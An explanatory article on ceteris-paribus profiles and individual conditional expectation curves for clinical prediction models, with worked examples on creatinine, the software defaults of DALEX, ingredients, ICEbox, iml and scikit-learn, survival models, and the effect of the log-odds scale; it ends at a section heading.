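# Ceteris-paribus profiles: how one patient's predicted risk varies with one numeric input

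## What is a ceteris-paribus profile?

A ceteris-paribus profile is a curve that shows how a model's prediction for one person varies with one numeric input while the other inputs stay fixed. In medicine, the prediction is usually a patient's risk. For example, a model may predict a 13% risk of dying within 28 days for a patient whose creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function) is 2 milligrams per decilitre. The profile shows what the model would predict if the patient's creatinine were 1 instead, or any other value in the range.

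Biecek and Burzykowski (2021), in *Introduction to Instance-level Exploration*, a chapter of their textbook *Explanatory Model Analysis*, ask what a patient's predicted risk of heart attack would be if the patient smoked half as many cigarettes a day. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026) reports interviews with cardiovascular clinicians, some of whom liked a table showing the predicted risk for a few altered versions of a patient. One found it interesting that lowering NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart failure, reduced the predicted risk less than raising haemoglobin did. Others found the table too dense for a working day. A profile shows the same kind of information as a line instead of rows of numbers.

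### The model behind the curve

The *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-AI)* defines a prediction model as any combination or equation of two or more predictors used to estimate an individual's probability of having or developing a health outcome. The predictors, or inputs, may come from the patient's history, an examination, a laboratory test or an earlier treatment. Here, the model is a function that takes one patient's inputs and returns one probability.

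Developers rarely write such a function by hand. They give an algorithm training data, which are records of past patients' inputs and outcomes, and the algorithm adjusts the function until its output fits those outcomes reasonably well. They should then measure its performance on different patients; the *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a guideline for reporting such studies, calls for evaluation data distinct from the training data. After training, the function stays fixed, and it can produce a new patient's prediction or a profile without the training data.

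Some models have formulas that can be read directly, without a curve. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and converts the sum into a probability p. The sum is the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), so each weight translates into a factor that multiplies the odds. Plate, Bert and colleagues give an example in *A comparison between neural networks and other statistical techniques*: men who smoke 20 to 29 cigarettes a day have 11.5 times the odds of lung cancer of men who do not smoke.

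Their own best model could not be summarised in such a sentence. It was a committee of 18 equally weighted neural networks, chosen from 36 that the team had trained on the smoking and drinking histories of cancer patients. The influence of, say, years of smoking is spread over many weights in all 18 networks, and it can differ with the values of the other inputs. The committee was only modestly more accurate than a simpler model. It cut the prediction error by 8.3% relative to a model with no inputs, compared with 7.1% for a logistic regression on age and years of cigarette smoking. Current models can be far larger, with thousands or millions of parameters (Kuźba, Baranowska and Biecek, 2019, *pyCeterisParibus*). A model whose behaviour people cannot work out from its formula is usually called a black box.

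But a black box still returns a prediction for any inputs one gives it, so one can learn about it by experiment. The simplest experiment is to change one input and watch the output.

### The definition

Take one patient and choose one numeric input. Replace its value with another, leave every other input at the patient's own value, and note the predicted risk. Repeat this for a grid of values across the range, and join the results with a line. That line is the ceteris-paribus profile, or profile for short. Biecek and Burzykowski, in *Ceteris-paribus Profiles*, give the definition as a formula, which in slightly simplified notation is:

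h(z) = f(x with input j set to z)

Here x is the list of the patient's inputs, f is the model, j is the index of the input under study, and z is the value tried for that input. The predicted risk at that value is h(z). Only z varies along the curve, and changing the patient, the model or the choice of input gives a different profile.

Suppose a model uses only age and creatinine, and its log-odds are −7 + 0.05 × age + 0.8 × creatinine. For a patient aged 70 with a creatinine of 2, the log-odds are −7 + 3.5 + 1.6 = −1.9, which corresponds to a risk of 13%. If creatinine is 3 and age stays at 70, the log-odds rise to −1.1 and the risk to 25%. The risk is 43% at a creatinine of 4 and 6% at 1, and these four risks form a rough ceteris-paribus profile for the patient.

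Plots of profiles usually mark the patient's observed value with a dot. In the example, the dot is at a creatinine of 2 and a risk of 13%. At that point the replacement changes nothing, so h(z) is the original prediction. Every other point on the curve is a prediction for a hypothetical patient whose inputs match the real patient's except for creatinine.

Because the definition includes the model f, two models can give the same patient quite different curves. The tutorial *Step 9. Ceteris Paribus* plots predicted mortality against age under four models for Steve, a 76-year-old man with cardiovascular disease. Predicted mortality jumps over age 80 in one model, a set of handcrafted rules, but climbs steeply from 60 onwards in the models that learned from data.

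A model with two inputs, such as age and creatinine, can be pictured as a surface whose height is the predicted risk. The profile for creatinine is the outline of a cut through that surface along the line where age equals the patient's age. With more inputs, there are more directions in which to cut, and each profile shows a smaller share of what the model does. *Gaussian perturbation interpretability for regression techniques to understand retrieval black-boxes* (2026), a paper from outside medicine, describes *ceteris paribus* curves as a complete picture of a model with one input and a good approximation near the observation when there are two, but much less informative as the number of inputs grows. That seems right, and it is a reason to treat a profile as showing only how one patient's predicted risk varies with one input.

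### The average over all patients

Many readers will have met a relative of the profile, the partial dependence curve, which describes a whole dataset. To find its height at a creatinine of 3, one sets every patient's creatinine to 3, leaves their other inputs alone, and averages the predicted risks. Since each of those predictions is a point on one patient's profile, the partial dependence curve is the average of all the profiles:

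partial dependence at z = (h₁(z) + h₂(z) + … + h_N(z)) / N

where N is the number of patients and each h belongs to one of them. The table applies the invented model to three patients. Each of the first three rows is a profile, and the last row is the partial dependence curve for a dataset that consists of just these three people.

| Predicted risk when creatinine is set to | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
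| Patient aged 50 | 2% | 5% | 11% | 21% |
| Patient aged 70 | 6% | 13% | 25% | 43% |
| Patient aged 85 | 12% | 24% | 41% | 61% |
| Average of the three | 7% | 14% | 26% | 42% |

In this case the average is a fair guide to the direction of every row's curve, though not to its level. In other cases the average can mislead badly, as Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2014) showed in *Peeking Inside the Black Box* with an artificial dataset of 1,000 observations. They made the outcome rise by 5 for each unit of one input when a second input was zero or positive, and fall by 5 when the second input was negative, which happened half the time. This is called an interaction, because the effect of one input depends on the value of another. When they fitted a flexible model to the data, the partial dependence curve was nearly flat, as though the first input hardly mattered, because the rising and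 falling halves cancelled. The individual curves formed two clear groups, one rising and one falling, so the flat curve matched none of them.

A milder version appears in Molnar's chapter *Individual Conditional Expectation (ICE)*, which plots the predicted probability of cervical cancer against age, with one line per woman. Most of the lines rise at around 50, and so does the average. For a few women whose predicted probability is already high when they are young, the line hardly changes with age. A clinician who had only the average curve would be wrong about those few, and could not tell whether a given patient was one of them.

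### Names and history

Partial dependence plots, which average ceteris-paribus profiles over the data, were published as a tool before the individual profiles were. Friedman (2001) introduced them in *Greedy Function Approximation* to help interpret models that add up many small decision trees, and noted that they work for any black box. One step in his derivation fixes the other inputs at specific values, which makes the model a function of the chosen input alone. This function is a ceteris-paribus profile, though he gave it no name of its own. He also suggested drawing it for a few randomly selected rows of the training data, to check how far individual curves stray from the average.

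In a paper posted as a preprint in 2013 and published in a journal in 2015, Goldstein and colleagues turned the check into the main display by drawing the curves of all N observations on the same axes, with points at the observed values. They called this an individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot. Each line is an ICE curve, which is the same thing as a ceteris-paribus profile. Most of the paper is about interpreting the lines together, but near the end they suggest drawing one curve per input for a single observation from outside the training data, which is almost exactly the clinician's situation.

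The Latin name, which means "other things being equal", took hold through software. Przemyslaw Biecek used it for an R package, *ceterisParibus*, first released in July 2018. The announcement on R-bloggers, *Ceteris Paribus Plots*, suggested "What-If Plots" as an alternative name, and its first example was how cancer-risk scores change with age. A Python version followed in 2019, and a textbook by Biecek and Burzykowski in 2021. The term is still used somewhat loosely. Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa (2025), in *midr*, make the most useful distinction: a ceteris-paribus curve is a single line, and an ICE plot is a collection of them.

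"What-if plot" is the friendliest of these names, but it can lead people to read the curve as a promise about the patient, when it only describes the model. "Conditional expectation" is misleading in a more technical way. In ordinary statistical usage, the expected risk conditional on a creatinine of 3 is the average risk among patients who have a creatinine of 3. Those patients will differ from others in more than their creatinine. They may well be older, for instance, and the average would reflect that too. An ICE curve instead holds the other inputs fixed at one patient's values, and Goldstein and colleagues use "conditional" to refer to those fixed values.

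The difference can be large. If a model ignores creatinine and predicts from age alone, every patient's profile for creatinine is flat, and so is the partial dependence curve. But if patients with high creatinine tend to be older, the average prediction will be higher among patients with a creatinine of 3 than among those with a creatinine of 1, and a plot of those averages will slope upwards. Friedman made the same distinction in 2001, pointing out that an average over the patients who actually have a given value mixes the model's dependence on that input with apparent dependencies that arise only because inputs are associated in the data. He preferred to leave the other inputs unchanged.

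Holding the other inputs fixed is the right way to find out what the model does with creatinine, and the flat line is the correct answer. However, some of the hypothetical patients along the curve may have combinations of values that a real person could hardly have.

### Profiles and attributions

Clinicians are at least as likely to encounter another kind of explanation, the attribution, of which SHAP is the best-known method. An attribution divides one prediction among the inputs. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient whose risk is 15% against an average of 10%, with +2 points attributed to age, +4 to blood pressure and −1 to current medications. A profile is a curve that shows how the prediction changes as one input changes, whereas SHAP gives that input a single number.

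The +4 for blood pressure compares the patient with the average, so the clinician can't learn from it what the predicted risk would be at a lower pressure. The prediction might fall steeply just below the patient's value or stay level over a wide range. Molnar, in *Ceteris Paribus Plots*, sees profiles as a way to fill this gap in attribution methods, which do not show how sensitive a prediction is to local changes.

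Padmanabhan and colleagues show both a SHAP explanation and an ICE curve for Patient 22, using a model of heart disease with 11 inputs. One input is the slope of the ST segment, a stretch of the electrocardiogram, which the model receives as a code for upsloping, flat or downsloping. Patient 22 had a flat slope, which according to SHAP raised the predicted probability by 0.14, although the patient's inputs together put the prediction 0.19 below the average. The ICE curve for the same input also covers the two slopes the patient did not have. It changes in the same direction as the population average and lies below it at all three codes.

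## How is the profile built for one patient?

To build a profile, a program makes altered copies of the patient's record and runs the model on each of them. The steps are:

1. Choose an input and a grid of values to try for it.
2. Copy the patient's row of inputs once for each value on the grid.
3. In each copy, overwrite the chosen input with one of the grid values.
4. Recompute every other input that is calculated from the chosen one, such as body mass index (BMI) from weight.
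5. Put the copies through the same preprocessing as the training data.
6. Run the model on each copy to get a predicted risk.
7. Plot the risks against the grid values, join the points with straight lines, and mark the observed value with a dot.

### A worked example

Take an invented model that predicts death within 28 days from age and creatinine (in milligrams per decilitre, mg/dL). Its weights differ from those of the earlier example:

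log-odds = −5 + 0.04 × age + 0.6 × creatinine

Patient A, also invented, is 70 years old and has a creatinine of 1.2. The log-odds are −5 + 2.8 + 0.72 = −1.48, which corresponds to a risk of 0.185. For a profile over creatinine, the copies of A's row look like this:

| Age | Creatinine | Log-odds | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.8 | −1.72 | 0.152 |
| 70 | 1.2 (observed) | −1.48 | 0.185 |
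| 70 | 2.0 | −1.00 | 0.269 |
| 70 | 4.0 | 0.20 | 0.550 |
| 70 | 8.0 | 2.60 | 0.931 |

Plotting the last column against the second gives A's profile, with the dot at 1.2 and 0.185. A real plot would use more values, but the arithmetic is the same. This model has no calculated inputs and no preprocessing, so steps 4 and 5 are not needed. With real clinical models, most of the mistakes happen in those two steps.

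### Inputs calculated from other inputs

Many models use both a measurement and a quantity calculated from it. Creatinine is often paired with the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of kidney function that laboratories calculate from creatinine, age and sex. By the 2021 CKD-EPI equation, a 70-year-old man has an eGFR of about 65 if his creatinine is 1.2, and about 15 if it is 4.0. A program that sets creatinine to 4.0 and leaves eGFR at 65 gives the model two contradictory values.

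The error can be large. Suppose A is a man and a variant of the invented model also uses eGFR:

log-odds = −3.34 + 0.04 × age + 0.3 × creatinine − 0.02 × eGFR

At A's observed values, this model gives the same risk as before, 0.185. At a creatinine of 4.0, the predicted risk is 0.59 if eGFR drops to 15 as it should, but only 0.35 if eGFR stays at 65. The second figure would make the model look much less sensitive to creatinine than it is.

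Common software does not recompute these inputs automatically. In the R package *ingredients*, the function documented in *Internal Function for Individual Variable Profiles* copies the row and overwrites only the named column. The code of ICEbox, the package that accompanies Goldstein and colleagues' paper, does the same. This is reasonable because general-purpose software has no information about which columns are calculated from others, but it means that whoever draws the profile must supply the formula.

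The recalculation usually goes in the prediction function, the code that takes rows of inputs and returns predictions. R-universe's *Individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves* explains that users of the R package *pdp* can write this function themselves, which gives them full control over how the predictions are made. A suitable function would recalculate eGFR and BMI in the altered rows before running the model, so the software can still change just one column.

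One check on the profile is that it must equal the patient's original prediction at the observed value. This check can't detect an eGFR that wasn't recalculated when creatinine changed, because the old eGFR of 65 is still correct at the observed creatinine of 1.2. The error appears only at other creatinine values. A better test is to print two or three of the altered rows and look for contradictions.

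The rule in step 4 changes other inputs only when they follow from the chosen one by arithmetic. Urea, another substance that the kidneys clear, tends to rise with creatinine, but no formula gives one from the other, so urea stays at the patient's value. *Causal dependence plots* presents a different kind of curve, in which changing one input also changes the inputs it causally affects. That requires assumptions about how the inputs affect one another, whereas recalculating BMI requires only the patient's height.

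Sometimes even the arithmetic linking the inputs leaves a choice. If a model uses weight, height and BMI, a profile over BMI could reach 35 by changing either weight or height. For an adult, the sensible choice is to change weight and keep height. A model might also use the rise in creatinine since admission. When the profile changes today's value from 1.2 to 4.0, the program could keep the admission value, which describes a patient who has deteriorated sharply, or raise both values, which describes a patient who arrived with poor kidney function. The model may well give these two hypothetical patients different risks, so whoever publishes the curve should report which one it describes.

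### Preprocessing

Most models receive clinical values only after preprocessing, which may convert units, fill in missing results, take logarithms, and rescale each input by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The altered copies must go through the same steps, using the constants estimated from the training data.

Suppose creatinine had a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.8 in training. The model then receives a creatinine of 4.0 as (4.0 − 1.2) / 0.8 = 3.5. If a program instead recomputes the mean and standard deviation from 101 copies of A's row, with creatinine spread evenly from 0.5 to 9.0, the mean is 4.75 and the standard deviation is about 2.5. The model then receives a creatinine of 4.0 as −0.3, which in training meant a value slightly below average. Age could not be standardized at all, because it is 70 in every copy and its standard deviation is therefore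 zero. The check at the dot catches this kind of mistake.

If A has no albumin result and the pipeline estimates one from the other inputs, including creatinine, the estimate will change as creatinine varies along the curve. Fixing albumin at the value estimated for the real A is closer to the idea of holding everything else equal. Letting it change more faithfully describes how the software a clinician would use treats such a patient, and seems the better default when the question is how that software behaves.

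### What it costs

A profile requires one prediction per grid point, plus one for the dot if the observed value is not on the grid. With a grid of 101 points, A's profile requires 102 predictions. Profiles for all 20 inputs of a 20-input model require 2,021 predictions, and profiles over creatinine for 1,000 patients require up to 102,000. A surface that varies two inputs together, at 101 values each, requires up to 10,202 predictions for one patient.

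One call to the model can usually handle many rows, so a profile can need far fewer calls than predictions. In *ingredients*, one call covers all the copies for an input, and *Ceteris Paribus Profiles aka Individual Variable Profiles* shows a separate call for the observed row, so A's profile needs two calls. These are nearly instantaneous for a logistic regression or a set of decision trees. The time needed matters more when each prediction is slow, or when the model is reached through a web service that accepts one patient at a time, in which case A's profile would need 102 requests. By default, *ingredients* computes profiles for all inputs, which *Step 9. Ceteris Paribus* warns may take a long time. Naming only the one or two inputs of interest avoids most of the wait.

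### Which values to try

The choice of grid can change the plotted profile considerably, even though the model stays the same. Suppose the developers trained the invented model on 1,000 patients whose creatinine, recorded to two decimals, ranged from 0.5 to 9.0. Of these patients, 900 had values below 2.0, 88 had values between 2.0 and 4.0, and 12 had values above 4.0. Laboratory values are typically distributed this way, with most people near normal and a long tail of very sick patients.

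An evenly spaced grid of 101 points runs from 0.5 to 9.0 in steps of 0.085. A percentile grid instead puts more points where there are more patients. Its first point is the lowest value in the data, its second is the value that 1% of patients fall below, and so on up to the highest value.

| Creatinine | Patients | Evenly spaced points | Percentile points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2.0 | 900 | 18 | 91 |
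| 2.0 to 4.0 | 88 | 24 | 8 |
| Above 4.0 | 12 | 59 | 2 |

The evenly spaced grid puts 59 of its 101 points above 4.0, though only 12 patients had values that high. The curve still looks as smooth and detailed there as anywhere else. The percentile grid has only two points above 4.0, the 99th percentile and the maximum.

With a percentile grid, the plot's horizontal axis still runs to 9.0, and a straight line fills the gap between the last two points. If the 99th percentile is 4.4, the line goes from a risk of 0.61 at 4.4 to 0.96 at 9.0. Halfway, at 6.7, a reader would take the risk to be 0.78, when the model predicts 0.86. The distortion can be worse with a model built from decision trees, because its predictions move in jumps. A jump at a creatinine of 5 would appear as a gentle slope across the whole gap.

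Percentile grids do handle data errors better than evenly spaced ones. Suppose someone typed 90 instead of 9.0 for one patient. The evenly spaced grid would then stretch to 90 in steps of 0.895, with only two points below 2.0, where nine-tenths of the patients are. The error would affect only the last point of the percentile grid. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (Langbein, Krzyziński and colleagues, 2025) similarly recommends percentiles or randomly sampled values because both roughly preserve the input's distribution and so avoid unrealistic values when there are outliers. This is right for most of the grid, but a percentile grid that includes the maximum still includes the worst outlier.

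An evenly spaced grid over a range chosen in advance is probably the best option for a single patient's creatinine. It shows jumps where they occur, and we can limit the range to values that the data cover. A grid from 0.6 to 4.0 in steps of 0.1 has only 35 points. The same grid works for every patient and model, so their curves are easy to compare.

### What the software does by default

Few people choose the grid themselves, so the defaults matter. They differ more than one might expect:

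| Software | Default grid | Range | Highest creatinine plotted in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ingredients* | 101 percentiles, duplicates dropped | Minimum to maximum | 9.0 |
| DALEX | 101 evenly spaced values | Minimum to maximum | 9.0 |
| ICEbox | Every distinct value in the data | Minimum to maximum | 9.0 |
| iml | 20 values | Minimum to maximum | 9.0 |
| scikit-learn | 100 evenly spaced values | 5th to 95th percentile | Between 2.0 and 4.0 |

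As the first two rows show, the default placement of points depends on which function is called. The 2026 manual by Biecek and Baniecki, *Effects and Importances of Model Ingredients*, gives percentiles as the default in *ingredients*. DALEX, a larger R package, relies on *ingredients* to calculate profiles, but its function `predict_profile` passes on the setting "uniform", which overrides that default. An older draft of *Ceteris-paribus Profiles* describes the DALEX function, so it gives uniformly placed values as the default. DALEX's help page, R Project's *Instance Level Profile as Ceteris Paribus*, wrongly gives "quantiles" as the default a few lines below the code that sets "uniform". The code determines the behavior, and it is the same in the newer version 2.5.3, which RDocumentation's *predict_profile* covers. Two people can therefore draw A's profile with the same model and data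 and get 59 points above 4.0 with DALEX but two with *ingredients* called directly.

The way a column is stored can change the grid. Both packages use percentiles or even steps only for columns of decimal numbers. If R stores age as whole numbers, the grid is every distinct age in the data, whichever setting the user picked. Rounding can also shrink the grid. If the laboratory had reported creatinine to one decimal, there would be only 15 distinct values from 0.5 to 1.9, so removing duplicates would reduce the 91 percentile points below 2.0 to about 15.

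ICEbox follows Goldstein and colleagues' original procedure, which evaluates each curve at the values observed in the data. In the example, this gives at most 250 grid points, because there are 150 possible two-decimal values below 2.0 and the 100 other patients add at most one each. At most 12 grid points lie above 4.0. If users request fewer points, the code in *R/ice.R* picks them evenly by rank from the list of distinct values. This is not quite a percentile grid, because a value shared by 30 patients counts only once, so rare high values get more of the points than they would in a percentile grid. ICEbox's log-odds option plots half of the log-odds as defined here, so A's dot would appear at −0.74 instead of −1.48.

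The iml package uses 20 values by default, according to the R Project help page *Effect of a feature on predictions*, which is coarse if the model has narrow jumps. In the example, 20 even steps would be 0.45 apart, too wide to show exactly where a threshold between 1.2 and 1.6 lies. The package also draws a different kind of plot, the accumulated local effects plot, unless the user sets the method to "ice".

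scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, is the only one of the five that leaves out the extremes by default. The manual page, scikit-learn's *PartialDependenceDisplay*, sets the limits at the 5th and 95th percentiles. In the example, 100 of the 1,000 patients have a creatinine of 2.0 or more, so the 95th percentile falls somewhere between 2.0 and 4.0 and A's curve stops there. The predictions of 0.550 at 4.0 and 0.931 at 8.0 never appear. This is a sensible default for a plot about a population. For one patient it has the drawback that the sickest patients fall outside their own curves: if A's creatinine were 5, the dot would have no line to sit on. Like iml, the library has to be told to draw individual curves, as its default is the partial dependence curve.

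ICEbox and scikit-learn take both the patients to draw and the grid values from the same table. If a user supplies only patient A, the table contains one creatinine value, 1.2, and the "curve" is a single point. iml stops with an error when a column has only one distinct value. In ICEbox, the user can build the curves for everyone and keep A's row, but the package sorts the rows by creatinine, so A's row may have moved. In scikit-learn 1.7 and later, the user can supply the grid values directly with the `custom_values` option. DALEX and *ingredients* avoid the problem because they take the patient and the reference data separately.

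That reference data need not be the training data. In *ingredients* it is whatever dataset the user attached to the model, often a validation set, and its minimum and maximum set the ends of the curve. A hospital that attaches its own records may get a curve over a range that the developers' data didn't cover. For a clinical display, it's safer to specify the grid explicitly. All the packages in the table allow this except ICEbox, where the user can choose only the number of points.

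The defaults also affect the dot, because *ingredients* calculates its height separately and does not add the observed value to the grid unless the user sets `variable_splits_with_obs` to true. For A this makes no visible difference, because the curve is smooth and the neighbouring grid points are close. If a model's predictions jump, the dot can sit noticeably above or below the line. Adding the observed value to the grid fixes this and requires only one more prediction, so there is little reason not to do it.

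### Models that predict survival over time

So far, the model has returned a single number, the risk of death within 28 days. Survival models return a curve for each patient, which gives the probability S(t) of still being alive, or free of some other event, at each time t after follow-up begins. Researchers use these models when follow-up varies, because they can use data from patients who left the study before the event occurred (known as censoring).

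The construction carries over with one change. Each altered copy of the patient's row now produces a survival curve instead of a point:

h(z, t) = S(t | x with input j set to z)

Langbein and colleagues set out this extension formally. A grid of 101 creatinine values and 50 time points gives 5,050 probabilities but still requires only 101 altered rows. The probabilities form a surface over creatinine and time, which can be plotted in two dimensions in several ways.

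One can put time on the horizontal axis and draw one survival curve for each of a few creatinine values. Or one can choose a time, such as one year, and plot the predicted risk by then, 1 − S(t), against creatinine. The second option is an ordinary ceteris-paribus profile, and a clinician can read it in the usual way. But its steepness depends on the time chosen. Suppose that an invented survival model multiplies patient A's rate of death by 1.5 for each additional 1 mg/dL of creatinine, and gives A the survival probabilities in the first row:

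| Predicted survival | 30 days | 1 year | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine 1.2 (observed) | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| Creatinine 3.2 | 89% | 61% | 21% |

The second row is calculated from the first. Two extra units of creatinine multiply the rate of death by 1.5² = 2.25, which in this Cox proportional hazards model raises each survival probability to the power 2.25. This adds 6 percentage points to the predicted risk of death at 30 days, 19 at one year and 29 at five years. A profile drawn from a survival model is therefore incomplete unless its label includes the time.

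Langbein and colleagues also propose averaging the survival probabilities over time, which leaves one number for each grid value (75% and 57% in the table). They call the result an ICE-T curve and say it retains the temporal dynamics, but it is hard to see how an average could. Their own simulation suggests a case where it would fail. They generated data for 3,000 patients with up to five years of follow-up, in which a treatment protected patients at first and harmed them later, as an effective but very invasive therapy might. They then fitted a standard Cox model and a random survival forest, which combines many decision trees. Only the forest reproduced the switch from benefit to harm. A standard Cox model cannot, because it assumes that treatment multiplies the rate of death by the same factor at all times, so one patient's survival curves with and without treatment never cross. If the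 forest's predictions were averaged over the five years, the early benefit and later harm would partly cancel, and the treatment could appear to have little effect.

The average also depends on which times are included. Langbein and colleagues average over the distinct event times in the data, so a period with many distinct event times counts for more than an equally long period with few. Clinicians will probably find two or three profiles at times that matter to the patient more useful than one averaged curve.

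Software may also put a different quantity on the vertical axis. For one common type of survival forest, *ice*, a manual page of the R package hstats, describes a choice between survival probability and cumulative hazard, with cumulative hazard as the default. Cumulative hazard is the rate of death added up over time. It rises as survival falls, so a reader who mistakes it for survival probability will take higher risk for lower risk. It can also exceed 1. For example, a cumulative hazard of 1.5 corresponds to a survival probability of 22%.

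## What can be read from the shape of the curve?

A profile's overall height depends largely on the inputs that stay fixed. Suppose patient B is 40 years old and, like patient A, has a creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL. The invented model gives B a risk of 0.064 and A a risk of 0.185. Their ages account for the entire gap, so we can't learn anything about creatinine from the difference in height.

On a smooth curve, the slope near the dot shows how sensitive the prediction is to small differences in the input. If A's creatinine were 1.4, the predicted risk would be 0.204, about 2 percentage points higher. A decision tree splits an input at certain values and returns the same prediction everywhere between two splits, so its curve is flat except for steps. For models built from trees, comparing the curve's heights at two clinically distinct values, such as 1.2 and 1.6, is better than looking at the slope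 at the dot.

A sharp step in the curve is weak evidence of a sharp threshold in the disease, because whether a curve has steps depends largely on the type of model. *Ceteris Paribus Plots* compares several models that predict a day's bicycle rentals. As temperature rises, the linear model's curve is a straight line and the single tree's has one jump. The random forest, which averages many trees, gives a smoother rise that levels off in hot weather. Where a curve bends can also depend on the model, as it did in the four curves for Steve, the 76-year-old with cardiovascular disease.

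The curve has to be read differently when the input's numbers are category labels. Padmanabhan and colleagues plot predicted heart disease against type of chest pain, and for some patients, including Patient 22, the line climbs sharply between types 3 and 4. There is no type 3.5, so only the line's heights at the type numbers are meaningful.

A flat stretch means the model's prediction for this patient is the same across that range, but the input may still matter a great deal for other patients. *Ceteris-paribus Oscillations*, another chapter of Biecek and Burzykowski's textbook, gives the example of a model that multiplies two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. For an observation with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the profile over x₁ climbs from 0 to 1. The profile over x₂ is flat because anything multiplied by 0 is 0, even though the formula treats the two inputs identically.

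Clinicians may care most about where the curve crosses a treatment threshold. Suppose a hospital treats patients with a predicted risk of 30% or more. A's curve reaches 30% at a creatinine of 2.25 mg/dL, and B's at 4.25. A's creatinine would have to be about 1 mg/dL higher to change the recommendation, so a laboratory error of 0.1 would not matter. A curve with a dip can cross the threshold more than once. A curve with steps might jump from 22% to 38% at a single value, and a trivial difference in a laboratory result near that value could then change the recommendation.

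### Risk and log-odds

The same profile can look quite different on another vertical scale. The table shows the effect of raising creatinine from 1.2 to 4.0 in the invented model.

| | Creatinine 1.2 | Creatinine 4.0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A, predicted risk | 0.185 | 0.550 | +0.364 |
| Patient B, predicted risk | 0.064 | 0.269 | +0.205 |
| Patient A, log-odds | −1.48 | 0.20 | +1.68 |
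| Patient B, log-odds | −2.68 | −1.00 | +1.68 |

A's risk rises by 36 percentage points and B's by 20, although the change in creatinine adds 1.68 to the log-odds for both patients, which multiplies their odds by 5.4. The two curves are therefore parallel in log-odds but not in risk.

The reason is that a given step in log-odds changes the risk most when the risk is near 50%, and very little when it is near 0% or 100%. In this model the slope of the risk curve is 0.6 × p × (1 − p), where p is the predicted risk. At a creatinine of 1.2, the slope is 9 points per mg/dL for A and under 4 for B. A's curve is steepest where it passes 50%, at 15 points per mg/dL, and flattens to about 4 by a creatinine of 8.0. The model's weight on creatinine is the same at every level, so the flattening does not mean that further increases are harmless according to the model.

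Dervovic, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Log Odds*, use a similar example from credit scoring to argue that even specialists can't easily work out these changes in their heads. Two customers have predicted risks of 0.10 and 0.25, and one extra unit of some input multiplies each customer's odds by five. The new risks are 0.357 and 0.625, so only the second customer passes the 0.5 line that marks "high risk". (The paper gives 0.625 as the size of the increase, but it is the new risk.)

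For decisions about one patient, risk is the natural scale, since treatment thresholds usually refer to it. Log-odds are better for seeing how a logistic model uses an input. Higher log-odds always mean higher risk, so steps, turning points and threshold crossings occur at the same creatinine on both scales. Only steepness and curvature change. Software differs in which scale it plots. The Python toolbox in PiML's *ICE (Individual Conditional Expectation)* uses probability by default and offers log-odds as an option, so checking the axis label helps when judging how steep a curve is.

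### When all patients have the same curve

The curves for A and B are parallel in log-odds because the invented model is additive. Its log-odds are a constant plus one term for each input, and each term depends on that input alone:

log-odds = α + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_p(x_p)

Each term f is a shape function, which can bend, jump or change direction. If only input j changes, from a to b, the other terms cancel and the log-odds change by f_j(b) − f_j(a) for every patient. Chang (2015), in *Additive Logistic Models as Interpretable Likelihood-Ratio Scores for AUC-Based Classification*, calls this the ceteris paribus principle for such models.

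One patient's profile, in log-odds, is therefore the shape function plus a constant. A's curve lies 1.2 above B's at every creatinine value, because A is 30 years older and each year adds 0.04. Given A's whole profile, one prediction for B is enough to draw B's profile. If the curve changes direction, as it might for a substance that is harmful at both low and high concentrations, it does so at the same input value for every patient.

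This makes additive models unusually easy to inspect. In *Neural Additive Models*, Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020) trained models that compute each term with a separate neural network. They point out that plots of the terms describe exactly how the model reaches a prediction. Restricting the model to a sum of terms reduced accuracy only slightly in predicting deaths in intensive care. Their model scored 0.830 on AUC, a common measure of how well a model ranks patients, compared with 0.832 for an unrestricted neural network and 0.844 for boosted trees.

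An additive model can't represent interactions. If high creatinine were more dangerous in older patients than in younger ones, the model would still use the same shape function for both groups, and that function might be wrong for each. Chang warns that the terms can absorb an interaction in a misleading way.

### When they do not

Goldstein and colleagues' artificial dataset, in which opposing curves average out to a flat line, has the formula

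Y = 0.2X₁ − 5X₂ + 10X₂ · 1(X₃ ≥ 0) + noise

where 1(X₃ ≥ 0) equals 1 if X₃ is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. The three inputs are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The last term produces the opposing curves over X₂: when X₃ is negative it disappears and the slope is −5, and otherwise the slope is −5 + 10 = +5.

By the formula, an observation's curve over X₃ is flat on both sides of zero and jumps by 10X₂ at zero. It rises by 8 if X₂ is 0.8 and falls by 8 if X₂ is −0.8. The average curve is again flat, so someone who saw only the averages might discard both X₂ and X₃.

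A single profile doesn't show whether the inputs interact. One patient's rising line over X₂ looks the same whether every patient's line rises or only half of the lines do. Finding an interaction requires comparing several patients' profiles, or redrawing one patient's profile after changing a second input.

Such comparisons depend on the scale. On the risk scale, the curves for A and B have different slopes, which a reader could easily mistake for an interaction between age and creatinine that the model does not contain. *Evaluating individualized treatment effect predictions* (2022) makes the same point about models of treatment, where an effect that is constant in log-odds varies between patients in risk, and vice versa. Log-odds is the sensible scale for a logistic model. A random forest has no equally natural scale because it often averages probabilities or votes directly, so whether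 its curves are parallel may depend on the scale chosen.

Even on the right scale, curves can differ in shape because of noise, overfitting or limited data. Padmanabhan and colleagues caution that this could explain why their profiles for oldpeak, a measurement from the electrocardiogram, were U-shaped for some patients and moved in one direction for others.

Goldstein and colleagues propose a visual test for whether the chosen input interacts with the others. The analyst creates 19 artificial datasets that resemble the real one but have no such interaction, fits the same kind of model to each, and hides the real ICE plot among the 19 others. If there were no interaction, a viewer would have a 1 in 20 chance of picking out the real plot. The real plot was easy to identify in data from a depression trial, with treatment as the chosen input, but easy to confuse with one of the others in data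 on white wine quality. The test is more work than most people will do for a bedside display, but it is a useful reminder of how varied the curves can look without an interaction.

### Centred and derivative curves

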